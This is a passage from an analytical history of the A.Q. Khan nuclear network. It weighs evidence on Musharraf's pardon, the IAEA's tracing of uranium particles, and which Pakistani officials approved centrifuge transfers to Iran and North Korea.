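Musharraf said he had to protect the nation and "the honor and dignity of our hero". He did face political danger, since he had survived two assassination attempts in late 2003 and both Islamist and liberal parties accused him of making Khan a scapegoat. Newsline (2004), a Pakistani news magazine, judged that the pardon helped calm public protest. An innocent government would have feared that anger as much as a guilty one, and perhaps more, because it would have been prosecuting a national hero for something it had failed to notice.

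Protecting nuclear secrets was also a reasonable motive. Khan knew how Pakistan's centrifuges worked, where it bought its parts and what it had received from China. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges most states to accept IAEA inspections. Musharraf refused to hand over documents or admit United Nations investigators, and his foreign minister, Khurshid Kasuri, promised to help the IAEA investigate Iran but said it could not "come and peep into our program". Any nuclear-armed state might have refused them too. But the need for secrecy does not explain why Musharraf also rejected an independent inquiry into the army's role, because Pakistani judges could have heard evidence in closed session.

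A trial was also risky because Khan's lawyers could have called generals as witnesses and asked them who let the crates leave Kahuta. Rediff's *A Q Khan's insurance papers with daughter* (2004) relays a Sunday Telegraph report in which unnamed Pakistani intelligence officials said Khan's daughter had taken papers and a recorded statement abroad. According to the report, the material implicated senior officers, including Musharraf, and the government dropped its plans for a trial when it discovered she had left. Three senior officials, among them the head of the ISI, then offered Khan a pardon in return for an apology and the papers. Khan apologised, but the officials were still waiting for the papers in mid-February.

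This story is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but it fits Khan's hint to his wife about hidden proof. The officials' explanation is also consistent with innocence, since they said they did not know what the papers contained and feared for the country's nuclear programme.

Fear of a trial implicates the army more than the other motives do, but it does not show that Musharraf's government had approved anything. Musharraf might have been protecting earlier army chiefs, or hiding incompetence. Newsline reports that Beg, Karamat and a third retired general, Zulfiqar Ali Khan, admitted to investigators that there had been negligence and an intelligence failure. A public trial would have exposed this even if none of the three had known about the sales.

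Pakistan also had relations with other states to protect. Musharraf warned that proof of official complicity could bring UN sanctions. A guilty government would have feared such proof most, but an innocent one could still have worried that Khan would falsely accuse the generals in court to save himself.

### Why Washington accepted the pardon

The United States could have made access to Khan a condition of its support, but it did not. The White House said it valued Musharraf's assurances that his government was not involved, and said Pakistan had broken up the network. Powell said he would raise the pardon with Musharraf but called it "a matter between Mr. Khan, who is a Pakistani citizen, and his government", according to Arab News' *Powell Concerned Over Qadeer's Pardon* (2004). Pakistan said Britain also wanted to move on from the affair.

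The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan and its proliferator* gives the most direct explanation, which is that the United States needed Pakistan's army for an offensive it was preparing against al-Qaeda and the Taliban along the Afghan border. A finding against the Pakistani government could have triggered American sanctions just when the United States needed its help. A Pakistani official in Washington confirmed to the newspaper that the offensive had priority and that neither country wanted Khan's revelations to disrupt it.

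This explains American restraint better than it explains the pardon, since Musharraf had his own reasons to avoid a trial. Washington's acceptance of his story is also poor evidence that it was true, because American officials had a strong interest in not proving it false. A more respectable reason for their patience was that they still needed Pakistan's help to trace the network's suppliers and customers.

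John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who worked on counterterrorism in Pakistan after September 2001, told the Indian news agency ANI in October 2025 that Saudi Arabia had asked the United States to leave Khan alone. The next month James Lawler, who had led CIA operations against the network, told ANI that Khan had some Pakistani generals and leaders on his payroll. If Lawler is right, those generals had a personal reason to prevent a trial, and bribery would explain their silence even if the government never decided to export. Lawler was much closer to the case than Kiriakou, but both men were speaking from memory more than twenty years later, and neither interview came with documents that others could check.

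### What the investigators received instead

Pakistan let the IAEA and the United States send Khan written questions, and Pakistani officials relayed the questions and his answers. This was a poor substitute for an interview, because an official could soften an answer or leave something out, and investigators could not follow up a vague reply or show Khan a document and watch his reaction. The arrangement was least useful for establishing whether the government had authorised the exports, because the officials relaying the answers worked for that government.

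According to diplomats quoted by China Daily in February 2004, the IAEA had not asked to interview Khan because it knew Pakistan would refuse. It instead interviewed other members of the network and the buyers. Those interviews helped it conclude in its November 2007 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, that Libya had originally ordered most of the items connected with a 1993 offer to Iran, but the network delivered them to Iran.

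But Khan might have filled some of the remaining gaps. The IAEA had a copy of a handwritten page listing what the network offered Iran in 1987, and twenty years later the agency still did not know who had written the page. Iran said the network had initiated the 1993 offer, but key members of the network described the events leading up to it differently, and the agency could not confirm Iran's version.

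### Tracing the uranium particles

Pakistan was more helpful about the centrifuges. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of HEU at Iranian centrifuge sites, although Iran said its centrifuges had never enriched uranium above 1.2 per cent U-235. Either Iran was hiding enrichment work or the particles had come in on second-hand equipment.

To find out, inspectors wiped dust from surfaces at workshops, storage sites and plants, then laboratories measured its isotopes. The proportion of U-235 shows how far someone had enriched the uranium. The proportion of U-236 helps to show whether the uranium had been in a reactor, because U-236 forms there and natural uranium contains almost none. A plant that enriches uranium recovered from used reactor fuel therefore leaves extra U-236 in its dust. If dust from two places has the same mixture of isotopes, it probably came from the same plant.

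By November 2004 the inspectors had taken about 300 samples in Iran. The table lists the main results from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) and what each suggests.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Iranian-made parts carried mostly low-enriched uranium; imported parts carried HEU as well | The HEU came in on the imports |
| Particles of about 54 per cent U-235 were on imported parts, and also in a pilot plant that had not yet started operating | The pilot plant had not made them |
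| Imported parts and a Tehran workshop had uranium of up to about 70 per cent, but almost no depleted uranium | The enrichment happened elsewhere, since it leaves depleted uranium behind as waste |
| Particles of about 36 per cent were concentrated mainly in one room of the workshop | There may have been a separate source |
| Many particles had extra U-236 | The plant that made them had used recycled uranium |

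Most of this evidence supported Iran's account before anyone from outside Pakistan had tested a part there. But the comparison with Pakistan was incomplete, because the IAEA, which did not name the country, had only the data that the supplier state chose to provide. Some data from a possible country of origin also showed extra U-236, but at a different level from the particles in Iran. The supplier's information also suggested that some of the HEU had come from elsewhere. The agency therefore did not rule out that Iran had enriched uranium in secret, imported some without declaring it, or bought used equipment from someone else.

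The IAEA next asked to sample centrifuges and parts in Pakistan. Pakistan had already refused to provide samples of its weapons-grade uranium, according to diplomats quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reports that Pakistan kept inspectors out of its facilities and at first resisted handing over samples. In March 2005 Pierre Goldschmidt, the IAEA's head of safeguards, told its governing board that the agency had agreed with the state concerned on how to sample some old parts (*Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*). But Musharraf said the same month that Pakistan had not decided.

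The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* says inspectors had by then taken samples at several places in Pakistan. That is probably a mistake, because the IAEA's report describes sampling at warehouses in another country, where Iran said the network had stored the parts on their way from the supplier.

Pakistan finally sent centrifuge parts to the IAEA in May 2005, so inspectors could test them without entering Kahuta. Dawn reports that a few Pakistani technical experts later reviewed the data with the agency. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the board that the results tended "on balance" to support Iran's claim that most of the HEU particles were foreign. He credited "the active cooperation of Pakistan" (ElBaradei, in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*).

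Pakistan's control over the parts does not weaken this result much. A failure to match would have meant little, because Pakistan could have sent clean parts or parts from a different plant. It is much harder to see how Pakistan could have faked a match, or why it would have wanted to, since the match tied the dust in Iran to its own machines.

The match did not explain all of the particles. Lewis (2005) quotes a diplomat close to the IAEA who predicted that the question of the low-enriched particles would "probably never be solved". According to the IAEA's November 2005 report, samples from the place where the network had supposedly stored the parts showed no nuclear material. Iran may have named the wrong place, or good packaging and the passage of ten years may have left no traces. In early 2007 the IAEA still described the source of the particles as unresolved. A year later it accepted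 that Iran's explanation for similar contamination at a university was not inconsistent with its data.

The most useful evidence for attribution is that the parts had already been used. A new rotor would not have carried HEU dust, so these machines had almost certainly been taken out of a Pakistani enrichment plant, past its guards. This makes it harder to believe that no official knew. But the particles could not show who ordered the removal, or whether the guards thought the shipment was authorised.

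Pakistan's help was limited in the same way with a 15-page document that Iran gave the IAEA, which described how to turn UF6 into uranium metal and cast it into hemispheres, a shape used in bomb cores. The agency passed the document to Pakistan, which confirmed in 2008 that it had an identical one. Pakistan risked little by helping to establish where the document came from, because Khan had already confessed to supplying Iran. It never gave comparable help on who had authorised the exports.

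### Confinement, sanctions and aid

Khan spent the years after the pardon under guard at his home in Islamabad. In February 2009 the Islamabad High Court declared him a free citizen, subject to a security agreement with the government that neither side published. He still could not travel freely, and in 2010 the government went back to court to restrict him further. He was petitioning the Supreme Court for freedom of movement as late as 2020.

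Khan's confinement is ambiguous evidence. It kept him from reviving his business, as foreign governments said they wanted, but it also kept him away from people who might ask about the generals. Pakistan's government could have prevented him from reviving the business and still allowed a supervised interview.

In January 2009 the United States imposed sanctions on 13 people and three companies connected with the network. The list included Khan, Farooq, Tahir and European, Turkish, South African and Malaysian associates, but no serving Pakistani official. The sanctions mainly barred those listed from doing business with the US government and trading with American firms. They came at least five years after most of those listed had made their last sale, and they did not give foreign investigators access to Khan.

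Later that year, Congress tried to use aid to pressure Pakistan. The Enhanced Partnership with Pakistan Act required the secretary of state to certify each year, as a condition of some military assistance, that Pakistan was helping to dismantle nuclear supply networks. The law's example of such help was providing "relevant information from or direct access to" Pakistanis connected with them. Pakistan could therefore qualify by providing information without producing Khan, and the secretary could also waive the condition on security grounds. Hillary Clinton signed a certificate in March 2011, although no American had interviewed Khan.

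Khan died on 10 October 2021, after contracting Covid-19, and received a state funeral.

### Switzerland destroyed its evidence

Like Pakistan, Switzerland kept evidence from foreign investigators. Swiss investigators had seized papers from Khan's supplier Friedrich Tinner and his sons, Urs and Marco. In May 2008 the Swiss president, Pascal Couchepin, announced that the government had shredded the files, reportedly some 30,000 documents. He said this would keep them from terrorists and unauthorised states.

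Some of the papers did contain nuclear weapon designs, so the danger was real. But Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, asked why the government could not have locked them away instead. Press reports linked the Tinners to the CIA, and critics suspected that Switzerland had destroyed the files to protect that relationship, possibly at Washington's request. Prosecutors later found copies of some papers in their own archive. In 2012 a court convicted all three Tinners, but none went back to prison. The sons had already served enough time, and the court suspended their father's sentence.

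The Swiss government destroyed evidence about centrifuge exports to Libya, apparently to protect weapon secrets and perhaps also an ally's intelligence work. Nobody seriously accuses it of ordering those exports, so Pakistan's secrecy alone doesn't prove that Pakistan directed the sales. In one respect Switzerland went further than Pakistan, because it couldn't recover the destroyed evidence, while Pakistan could have allowed an interview at any time before Khan died.

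### The IAEA's visit in 2026

Pakistan did invite an IAEA team to review its nuclear security from 28 September to 9 October 2026. It was the country's first such mission since the IAEA began them in 1995. The missions advise governments on the guards, barriers and procedures that prevent theft, sabotage and unauthorised entry. According to Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026), seven experts reviewed Pakistan's laws and regulations and visited one site, a power reactor in Karachi that closed in 2021. They called the national system "robust" and said Pakistan was applying it properly at that site. They also recommended improvements, which the IAEA did not publish, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026).

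The team did not inspect any nuclear weapons facilities, which were outside the scope of the visit, according to NDTV. That excluded Kahuta, and the mission had no mandate to reopen the question of who had approved Khan's exports. Its good marks were for physical protection, which is designed mainly to stop people from taking material without permission, whereas Khan ran the laboratory and could sign for a shipment himself.

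## Who in Pakistan approved the transfers to Iran?

Khan could sign for a shipment himself, but he claimed that he sent nothing to Iran until a general told him to. Iranian officials, two Americans and several Pakistani politicians have also described the dealings. They support him on one important point, that General Mirza Aslam Beg, army chief from 1988 to 1991, wanted to share nuclear technology with Iran. But Iran says it already had parts and drawings from the network in 1987, when Zia was in power and Beg was not yet army chief.

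### The Dubai offer of 1987

Iran decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007). On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization wrote to the prime minister that the work "should be treated fully confidentially". The prime minister, who was Iran's head of government, approved the purchase by endorsing the letter on 5 March. Nobody has produced a comparable document from the Pakistani side.

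The network made its offer in Dubai in 1987. *1987 Meeting Between Iran and AQ Khan Network* (Lewis 2005) cites a Washington Post report that three Iranian officials met Heinz Mebus, a German, and Mohamed Farouq, the Sri Lankan middleman. (Farouq is not the KRL official Mohammed Farooq.) The handwritten page that Iran later showed the IAEA lists a disassembled sample centrifuge, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. The network also offered equipment for turning enriched uranium into metal and casting it. Iran says it received only parts of two dismantled centrifuges and their drawings, along with casting instructions it had not requested. The IAEA found Iran's account consistent with interviews with network members and with its own procurement inquiries.

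No Pakistani official appears in this account of the meeting. If anyone in the government approved the offer, it was probably Zia or someone close to him, because he made the nuclear decisions himself. He did allow some cooperation with Iran. The Arms Control Association mentions a reported 1986 nuclear agreement, whose terms are unknown, and says Iranian scientists trained in Pakistan in 1988. *Iran, Pakistan and nukes*, an article from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says Zia approved unpublicised cooperation in 1987 but limited it to non-military work. It also cites a retired Pakistani scientist who said he told Zia, shortly before Zia's death in August 1988, about Iran's interest in "non-peaceful nuclear matters", and that Zia told him to "play around" but give away nothing substantial.

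If the scientist's story is true, Zia knew that Iran wanted more than civilian help and preferred to string Iran along. Supplying a few old parts might fit that approach, but supplying the materials for 2,000 centrifuges that the network had offered a year earlier would not. The story does not show that Zia knew what Farouq and Mebus had offered in Dubai.

*Iran and Dr Khan's ego*, published by the British security think tank BASIC, quotes claims from the book *The Nuclear Sphinx of Iran* that Iranian students learned centrifuge technology at Khan's own laboratory in Kahuta and that Khan travelled secretly to Iran in February 1986. Foreign students could hardly have got into Kahuta without the army's consent, so their training there, if confirmed, would be strong evidence of official approval under Zia. But the book relies partly on unnamed intelligence sources, and Khan wrote that he had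 never set foot in Iran.

### One package or two?

In his long statement to investigators, Khan left out the Dubai offer and began with Beg's request of early 1989. Khan wrote that Beg believed a nuclear Iran would be "a shield" between Pakistan and the West. According to Physics Today's *Khan cites help given to Iran* (2009), Khan gave a similar reason on television that year, when he boasted that he and other senior officials had guided Iran to a network of suppliers.

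Khan wrote that Ali Shamkhani, a senior Iranian commander, flew to Islamabad in 1989 or 1990 to collect nuclear weapons that Beg had promised. *Khan's story* (Smith and Warrick, 2010), a Washington Post article, adds details from another of Khan's papers. In that version, Shamkhani wanted three finished weapons and became angry when Admiral Iftikhar Sirohey, chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs, tried to discuss other matters first. Shamkhani reminded Sirohey that Zia had made the promise before Beg did. Beg then pressed Bhutto and her adviser Imtiaz to keep the promise, but Iran got only old P-1 parts and drawings.

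Sirohey told the newspaper that he did not recall the meeting or any deal to sell weapons. Albright and Brannan also doubt the promise, because Pakistan then had little weapon-grade uranium and regarded its bombs as critical to its survival. But an unnamed former Pakistani official told Smith and Warrick that Shamkhani did come for help with nuclear weapons and "thought he had a deal".

Khan's package closely resembles the one Iran dates to 1987, since both consisted of drawings and parts of two P-1 machines. Iran reported no other delivery before January 1994 to the IAEA. If both sides are describing the same delivery, Khan shifted its date by about two years and his defence fails, because Imtiaz returned to government only when Bhutto took office in late 1988 and could not have given KRL an instruction in 1987.

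There may also have been two similar packages. Albright and Brannan say that the network supplied Iran "during and after" the 1987 meeting. The American ambassador Jackie Sanders cited press reports that the Dubai offer was meant to be the first of many "phases", according to the Arms Control Association. The former Pakistani official said that Khan accelerated secret aid after Shamkhani's visit, which implies that the aid had already begun. Iran had a good reason to leave out a package that followed a request for bombs, because it has always denied wanting them. In 2005 the IAEA was still asking what contacts had taken place between 1987 and 1993. Two years later it described Iran's answers about that period only as "not inconsistent" with its findings.

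Beg's request did not start the trade, since there had already been a delivery in 1987. At most, it gave Khan official cover for something his associates were already doing. Albright and Brannan conclude that Beg's promise of bombs and Khan's story of a consolation prize cannot both be true. That goes a little too far, because the 1987 delivery does not rule out another one in 1989 or 1990.

### What Beg wanted

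Some of the evidence about Beg comes from Henry Rowen, who was an assistant US defense secretary when he met Beg in Pakistan in January 1990. In *Pakistan threatened to give nukes to Iran, ex-officials say*, published by APARC, a Stanford University research centre, Rowen recalls Beg warning that without enough American support "we may be forced to share nuclear technology with Iran". Rowen replied that Pakistan would be "in deep trouble" if it gave Iran nuclear weapons. He did not know whether Beg was bluffing, and he says the administration did little about the warning.

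The threat is good evidence that Beg thought he could deliver the technology, but weaker evidence that he had already approved a transfer, because people usually threaten what they have not yet done. Rowen was also surprised that Pakistan would consider helping Iran. Yet Treverton and Arms write in *The father of Iran's nuclear programme* that the CIA knew about the 1987 sale by 1989. If they are right, either the news had not reached Rowen or, like the CIA's analysts, he thought the sale was an isolated episode.

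Robert Oakley, the American ambassador in Islamabad at the time, told Smith and Warrick that he thinks Beg urged and approved Khan's help to Iran. His opinion deserves some weight because of his position, but the article does not give his reasons.

Two former Pakistani ministers also accused Beg. Ishaq Dar, a former finance minister, told the Senate in February 2004 that Beg had tried "rather rudely" to persuade Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif to sell nuclear technology to Iran, and that Sharif told him to "go away" (Dawn). Dar led Sharif's party in the Senate and had an interest in showing that Sharif refused. But he accepted the government's claim that no state institution had taken part, and suggested that an individual in the army could have done what an individual scientist had done. Chaudhry Nisar Ali Khan, the other former minister, quoted Beg as saying, "We can sell the bomb to Iran at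 any price", according to the Observer Research Foundation.

The study that Fitzpatrick edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies found that Beg negotiated a $6 billion sale of weapons technology in 1989 and that the Iranian leader Hashemi Rafsanjani asked Bhutto to consent, according to Klasra (2007), *Rafsanjani wanted Benazir to clear $6bn nuclear deal*. She refused. *Pakistan Iran Nuclear Links* (2007), a summary of the same study on the blog Uskowi on Iran, says that Beg's successor Asif Nawaz reached another agreement in 1991, in exchange for Iranian oil. Oakley put pressure on Sharif, who then told Rafsanjani that he could not carry out the deal because parliament would not approve it.

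If this is accurate, Beg and his successor as army chief both tried to trade nuclear technology with Iran. Neither could complete a sale on that scale without the prime minister's approval. Rafsanjani evidently knew this, because he asked Bhutto to approve a deal that Beg had already negotiated. Khan, however, could send a few boxes of used parts without a treaty or a budget.

Beg denies all of it. He called Rowen's account a "blatant lie" and said his accusers were trying to damage relations between Pakistan and Iran (Dawn). In a 2004 interview with Newsline, he said he had never taken an Iranian offer to Sharif and that Dar was "not in the picture" at the time. He blamed a Jewish conspiracy but gave no evidence. He thought the scientists might have told Iran which companies to approach, but did not consider that a crime.

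Beg's accounts of what he told the Iranians are less firm. Tertrais's *Khan's Nuclear Exports* (2008) records his claim that he and Bhutto played "ping-pong" with them, each sending them to the other. He told Smith and Warrick that an Iranian delegation raised nuclear technology with him in 1988 and that he advised them to see Bhutto. In 2006 he recalled telling a delegation in 1990 that Iran could have a bomb but must make it itself. In 2009 he said on Pakistani television that he had "always" urged the transfer of nuclear arms to Iran. Beg has more or less admitted to the policy while denying that he acted on it. His denial could be true in a narrow sense, because in Khan's account Beg asked for the help but Imtiaz gave the instruction to pack the boxes.

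### Imtiaz, Bhutto and Niazi

The case against Imtiaz depends almost entirely on Khan's account, since the report attributed to the ISI may only repeat Khan's answers. Khan wrote that he was away when Imtiaz first asked for the parts, so Imtiaz approached a KRL colleague, Dr Hashmi, who told him to wait for Khan's return. Investigators could have asked Hashmi whether Imtiaz made this request.

Even if Imtiaz gave the instruction, it is unclear whether he spoke for the government. He advised the prime minister on nuclear matters, so KRL would have had some reason to treat his word as hers. But Khan only inferred that Bhutto had agreed, and her reported decisions suggest she had not. She said she set a policy in December 1988 against exporting nuclear technology, and she reportedly turned down the $6 billion deal. According to the Arms Control Association, she also said that officers and scientists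 who wanted to export approached her several times between 1988 and 1990, and that the scientists believed "they could earn tons of money".

Bhutto told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that she had not known of any breach while in office. She also found it "difficult to accept" that scientists had broken government policy on their own. Her denial may be true, but she had plenty of warning. Tertrais reports that Rafsanjani told her in 1989 about a nuclear offer from Pakistan's military, and by her own account people in the programme were pressing her to allow exports. She therefore had reason to find out what KRL was sending abroad, but it is doubtful that she had the power to do so, given how little the president and the army chief shared with her. Beg insists that she controlled the programme and that politicians who deny having had control "are lying". He and Bhutto each had an obvious interest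 in saying that the other was in control.

Nobody independent of Khan has said that Bhutto let some old parts go to Iran. His version is still possible, because she could have refused to sell bombs and then allowed the parts to go to placate Beg and the Iranians.

The role of Dr Niazi, the Bhutto family friend, is less clear. Khan wrote that he handed the boxes to Niazi, whom he called a confidant of both Bhutto and Imtiaz, which suggests that Niazi was the government's courier. But according to the report published by Fox News, Niazi arranged the first contact between Farouq and the Iranians and later took a share of their money. Farouq was already dealing with Iran in 1987, so Niazi must have introduced them by then, when Bhutto was in opposition and could not authorise anything. On that evidence he was a well-connected broker, though he may have carried a message for the government later.

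In 1994 or 1995, Niazi asked Khan to meet some Iranian scientists who were passing through Karachi. Bhutto was prime minister again by then, but Khan did not claim that she had sent Niazi.

### Parts for 500 centrifuges

Iran told the IAEA that the network approached it again in 1993, making an oral offer to an employee of an Iranian company that bought computer equipment for the state planning organisation. The head of that organisation had no authority over nuclear purchases and reported the offer to more senior officials, and the Atomic Energy Organization took over. Iran has no written record of the offer.

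The deliveries are better documented. Iran produced papers for four shipments in 1994 and 1995. The earliest dated from January 1994, although Iran had said its officials first met the middlemen in October 1994. Iran then explained that one of them had made two earlier trips, in August and December 1993, and stamps in his passport appeared to support this. The papers do not list the contents of the crates.

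These dates also cast doubt on Khan's account. He described the scientists in Karachi as beginners who had made no progress, and said he sent them away with advice to read the published literature. Smith and Warrick report that in a later note he said he agreed to send centrifuge parts after that meeting. If the meeting took place in 1994 or 1995, as he wrote, the shipments had almost certainly started before it.

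Even by Khan's own account, the old approval he relied on covered parts of two machines, and the new order was for 500. By January 1994 Beg had retired. Bhutto's first government had left office more than three years earlier, but she had recently returned as prime minister, so Khan could have asked her for a new decision.

The network's handling of the order also looks more like trade than policy. The IAEA found that most of the goods had been meant for Libya, so the suppliers were moving stock from one customer to another. When the Iranians complained about the quality of the P-1 parts, the network gave them a full set of P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Iran told the IAEA this, and key members of the network confirmed it. A government would have had more reason to protect the P-2, Pakistan's better machine, than the worn-out P-1, yet the network used the P-2 design as compensation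 for bad parts. Khan's long statement does not mention these drawings in connection with Iran, and none of the witnesses claims that an official approved their transfer.

Farouq's nephew, B.S.A. Tahir, gave Malaysian police some information about the shipping. Their 2004 report, as Smith and Warrick summarise it, describes parts passing through Dubai and onto an Iranian-owned ship. The copy republished by Iran Watch opens with allegations about Libya that outside representatives had brought to the police, so they were questioning Tahir as a suspect. Khan complained that Tahir was telling "all sorts of stories to save himself", but the route Tahir described fits Iran's account of buying through middlemen in Dubai.

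### Billions for the army, millions for the middlemen

The sums that witnesses mention differ enormously, mainly because some are prices from a negotiation and others are payments.

| Sum | For what | Where it went | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost $10 billion" | Bombs and technology, about 1989–90 | No sign that Iran paid | Khan, quoted by Smith and Warrick |
| $6 billion | Weapons technology, 1989 | Bhutto refused the deal | Klasra |
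| $12 billion | Nuclear technology, under Sharif | Beg denies passing on any offer | Newsline |
| $5 million | Drawings of plant equipment | Farouq, Niazi and an account under a false name | Fox News |
| $3 million | Centrifuge parts, mid-1990s | Khan's associates | Malaysian police, summarised by Smith and Warrick |
| $3 million | Designs and a starter kit, 1987 | Not stated | Treverton and Arms |

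The $6 billion deal was worth 1,200 times as much as the $5 million payment. The former Pakistani official told Smith and Warrick that Beg saw the trade as a way to solve "the Army's endless budget problems". That supposed motive makes sense only for the larger sums, because a few million dollars would not have helped much. The two $3 million figures may be the same payment, which different sources attach to different deals. The police figure is probably the better guide to the date, because it came from questioning a participant.

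Smith and Warrick report that Khan also used the false name on the account, Haider Zaman, in a government-issued passport to hide some of his foreign travel. Someone in the Pakistani state had therefore helped him travel in secret, perhaps so that he could make purchases for the country's own programme, but he could also have used the same cover for private business. Khan told Henderson that the money went to associates and that he kept none of it, which some American officials find implausible.

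None of these accounts traces Iranian money to the army's budget or to Beg. This counts against a sale by the state, though not decisively, because Beg's other reported motive was strategic and a government can give technology away. The lack of a money trail to the army or Beg fits better with what Pakistani officials told selected journalists in December 2003. *Link Leaks* (Henderson, 2004) reports their claim that rogue scientists had sold secrets to Iran through German go-betweens and two Sri Lankan businessmen, and had acted "entirely" for money. This is a fair description of the Dubai trade, but it omits Beg, who was offering Iran much more.

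### The degree of involvement at each step

The evidence suggests that the 1987 delivery was somewhere between undetected and tolerated. Zia's government was cooperating with Iran and may have known what Iran really wanted, but nobody has shown that any official knew of the offer in Dubai. Confirmation that Iranian students had trained at Kahuta would make official approval more likely.

If a package went to Iran in 1989 or 1990, "approved" describes the transfer best. The army chief, Beg, favoured the help and the prime minister's adviser may have ordered it, but Prime Minister Bhutto's stated policy was against exports. Khan's guess that Bhutto consented is not enough evidence to call the transfer "directed". If no package went in those years, Beg tried to arrange a sale and failed, and Khan later used the attempt to excuse an earlier delivery.

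Khan appears to have made the decision himself in the mid-1990s. The P-2 drawings could have reached Iran without any official noticing, particularly as the network kept copies of its drawings in Dubai. The P-1 parts would have been harder to remove unnoticed, because the uranium dust on them ties them to a guarded plant. Officials may have tolerated their removal, or the guards may have accepted Khan's word as its director.

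Leonard Spector, an American proliferation specialist, told Smith and Warrick that most observers now think "senior elements of Pakistan's military" directed Khan's work for Iran. This claim fits Beg's years fairly well, if "directed" means encouraged by an army chief. It is much less convincing for the Dubai offer or the 500 centrifuges, which together account for everything Iran admits receiving.

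## Did the army run the North Korean deal, and did Khan run the Libyan one?

The evidence suggests that the army was behind the North Korean sale and that Khan ran the Libyan one. Pakistan had an official missile contract with North Korea, North Korean engineers worked inside KRL, and Khan said an army chief took money and agreed to the export of centrifuges. Libya had no comparable contract. It bought most of its equipment through middlemen in Dubai, who ordered the parts from factories in other countries, and the largest deliveries came after Khan had lost control of KRL.

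### A missile contract brings North Koreans to Kahuta

Khan wrote that the prime minister and the army chief approved a contract for a missile with a 1,500 km range. He led a delegation to North Korea that included a general, an admiral and a colonel. Around 1993 or 1994, a North Korean team received official permission to stay at Kahuta, where it taught KRL's staff to make the missile's components. This part of the trade was clearly state policy, and Musharraf later defended it in public.

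The contract also put the visitors next to the centrifuges. They worked mostly in two machine shops that made centrifuge parts too. The Pakistani engineer building the rocket engine needed their help every day, and he ran a shop that made rotor tubes and had a test stand for the P-2. Khan thought it "quite possible" that this engineer had explained some details of the machines. Knowledge could have leaked this way without anyone deciding to export it, although the government had created the opportunity by housing foreign engineers in an enrichment laboratory.

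Khan's account of the decision to send complete machines begins in 1996, when army headquarters owed the North Koreans money for the missiles. Someone there advised Kang Thae-yun, North Korea's representative in Pakistan, to pay a general named Ziauddin to get the payment released. Kang gave Ziauddin a suitcase containing $500,000. Ziauddin told the army chief, General Waheed, and the two men returned the cash.

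Karamat, then chief of the general staff, heard about the suitcase and telephoned Khan. According to Khan, Karamat asked for the same sum for "some secret army funds" and promised to approve the overdue payments in return. Khan collected the cash from Kang and delivered it. After Karamat became army chief he asked for more, and Kang's superior offered another $2.5 million if Pakistan helped with enrichment. Khan wrote that Karamat agreed and that KRL then prepared 20 old P-1 machines. When the North Koreans also asked for four P-2s, Khan wrote, he went back to Karamat for separate approval. He says he handed over the $2.5 million in cash at Army House.

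If this is true, the North Koreans paid the first instalment to bribe an officer so that they could collect a debt, and only the second bought centrifuges. Waheed's refusal of the suitcase also suggests that the army had no settled practice of taking North Korean money. The Arms Control Association cites an earlier account that listed Waheed among the army chiefs who knew of nuclear aid to North Korea, but Khan does not accuse him of that in his statement.

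Khan also says the prime minister approved the missile contract, but he mentions no such approval for the centrifuges. So even by his own account, the army chief agreed to the export privately. The transfer would therefore count as "approved", since there is no sign of a government decision.

### Whose aircraft carried the machines?

Khan wrote that the North Koreans took the centrifuges away "in their own plane", which also brought missile parts to Pakistan, and that security staff were always present to check cargo in both directions. At least one official probably saw the crates when the two dozen machines left.

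But the guards who saw the crates may not have known what was in them. The missile contract gave them good reason to expect North Korean flights and return cargo, and Khan, as director, could have told them that the crates were part of the official trade. The gate passes might have shown what the guards believed they were releasing, but Khan had advised his colleagues not to keep such papers.

The army's behaviour changed later. The Arms Control Association reports that Pakistan began investigating possible nuclear transfers in 2000, and that the ISI raided a plane Khan had chartered to North Korea but found nothing. Musharraf said he forced Khan to retire from KRL in 2001 to stop him passing on more secrets. If the army had still been running the trade, it would have had little reason to search its own shipment, unless it wanted a record that it had investigated.

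The raid fits better with a change of army chief. Karamat left office in October 1998, so any permission he had given was at least a year old by the time of the raid. General Kidwai later confirmed that Khan's network sent about a dozen centrifuges in 2000, so the ISI either searched the wrong flight or missed the cargo. Musharraf's government evidently suspected Khan by that time but left him in charge of KRL until March 2001. The last shipments could reasonably be called "tolerated" if officials knew about them, or "undetected" if they only had suspicions.

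### The letter of July 1998

The only document said to come from the North Korean side is a one-page letter in English, dated 15 July 1998 and marked "Secret" and "By Hand". It appears to be signed by Jon Byong Ho, the Workers' Party secretary responsible for military procurement. According to a specialist's analysis published by Arms Control Wonk, the letter was mainly meant to introduce a Mr Yon, who was replacing Kang in Pakistan.

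The letter says that "3 millions dollars have already been paid" to one Pakistani officer and that another had received half a million dollars and some jewellery. The National, which carried the Washington Post's story about the letter in 2011, identifies the officers as Karamat and Lieutenant General Zulfiqar Khan. The writer also asks A.Q. Khan to give Yon the agreed documents and components, "to be flown back when our plane returns after delivery of missile components". This method and the sum for Karamat match Khan's statement, but the letter and the statement both came from Khan, so their agreement proves little.

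The Washington Post showed the letter to people who might recognise a forgery. An American intelligence official said it contained accurate details that only a handful of people in the three countries knew. Another official said government experts had examined a copy and thought the signature looked authentic. Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of Khan, said the letter resembled other North Korean notes he had seen, which usually had no letterhead. He had also heard similar accounts, from senior Pakistanis, of payments.

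Both generals denied the allegations. Karamat called them "malicious with no truth in them whatsoever" and said A.Q. Khan was trying to shift the blame, while Zulfiqar Khan called the letter "a fabrication". A senior Pakistani official pointed out that the letter had no letterhead or seal, but Heinonen's experience largely removes that objection.

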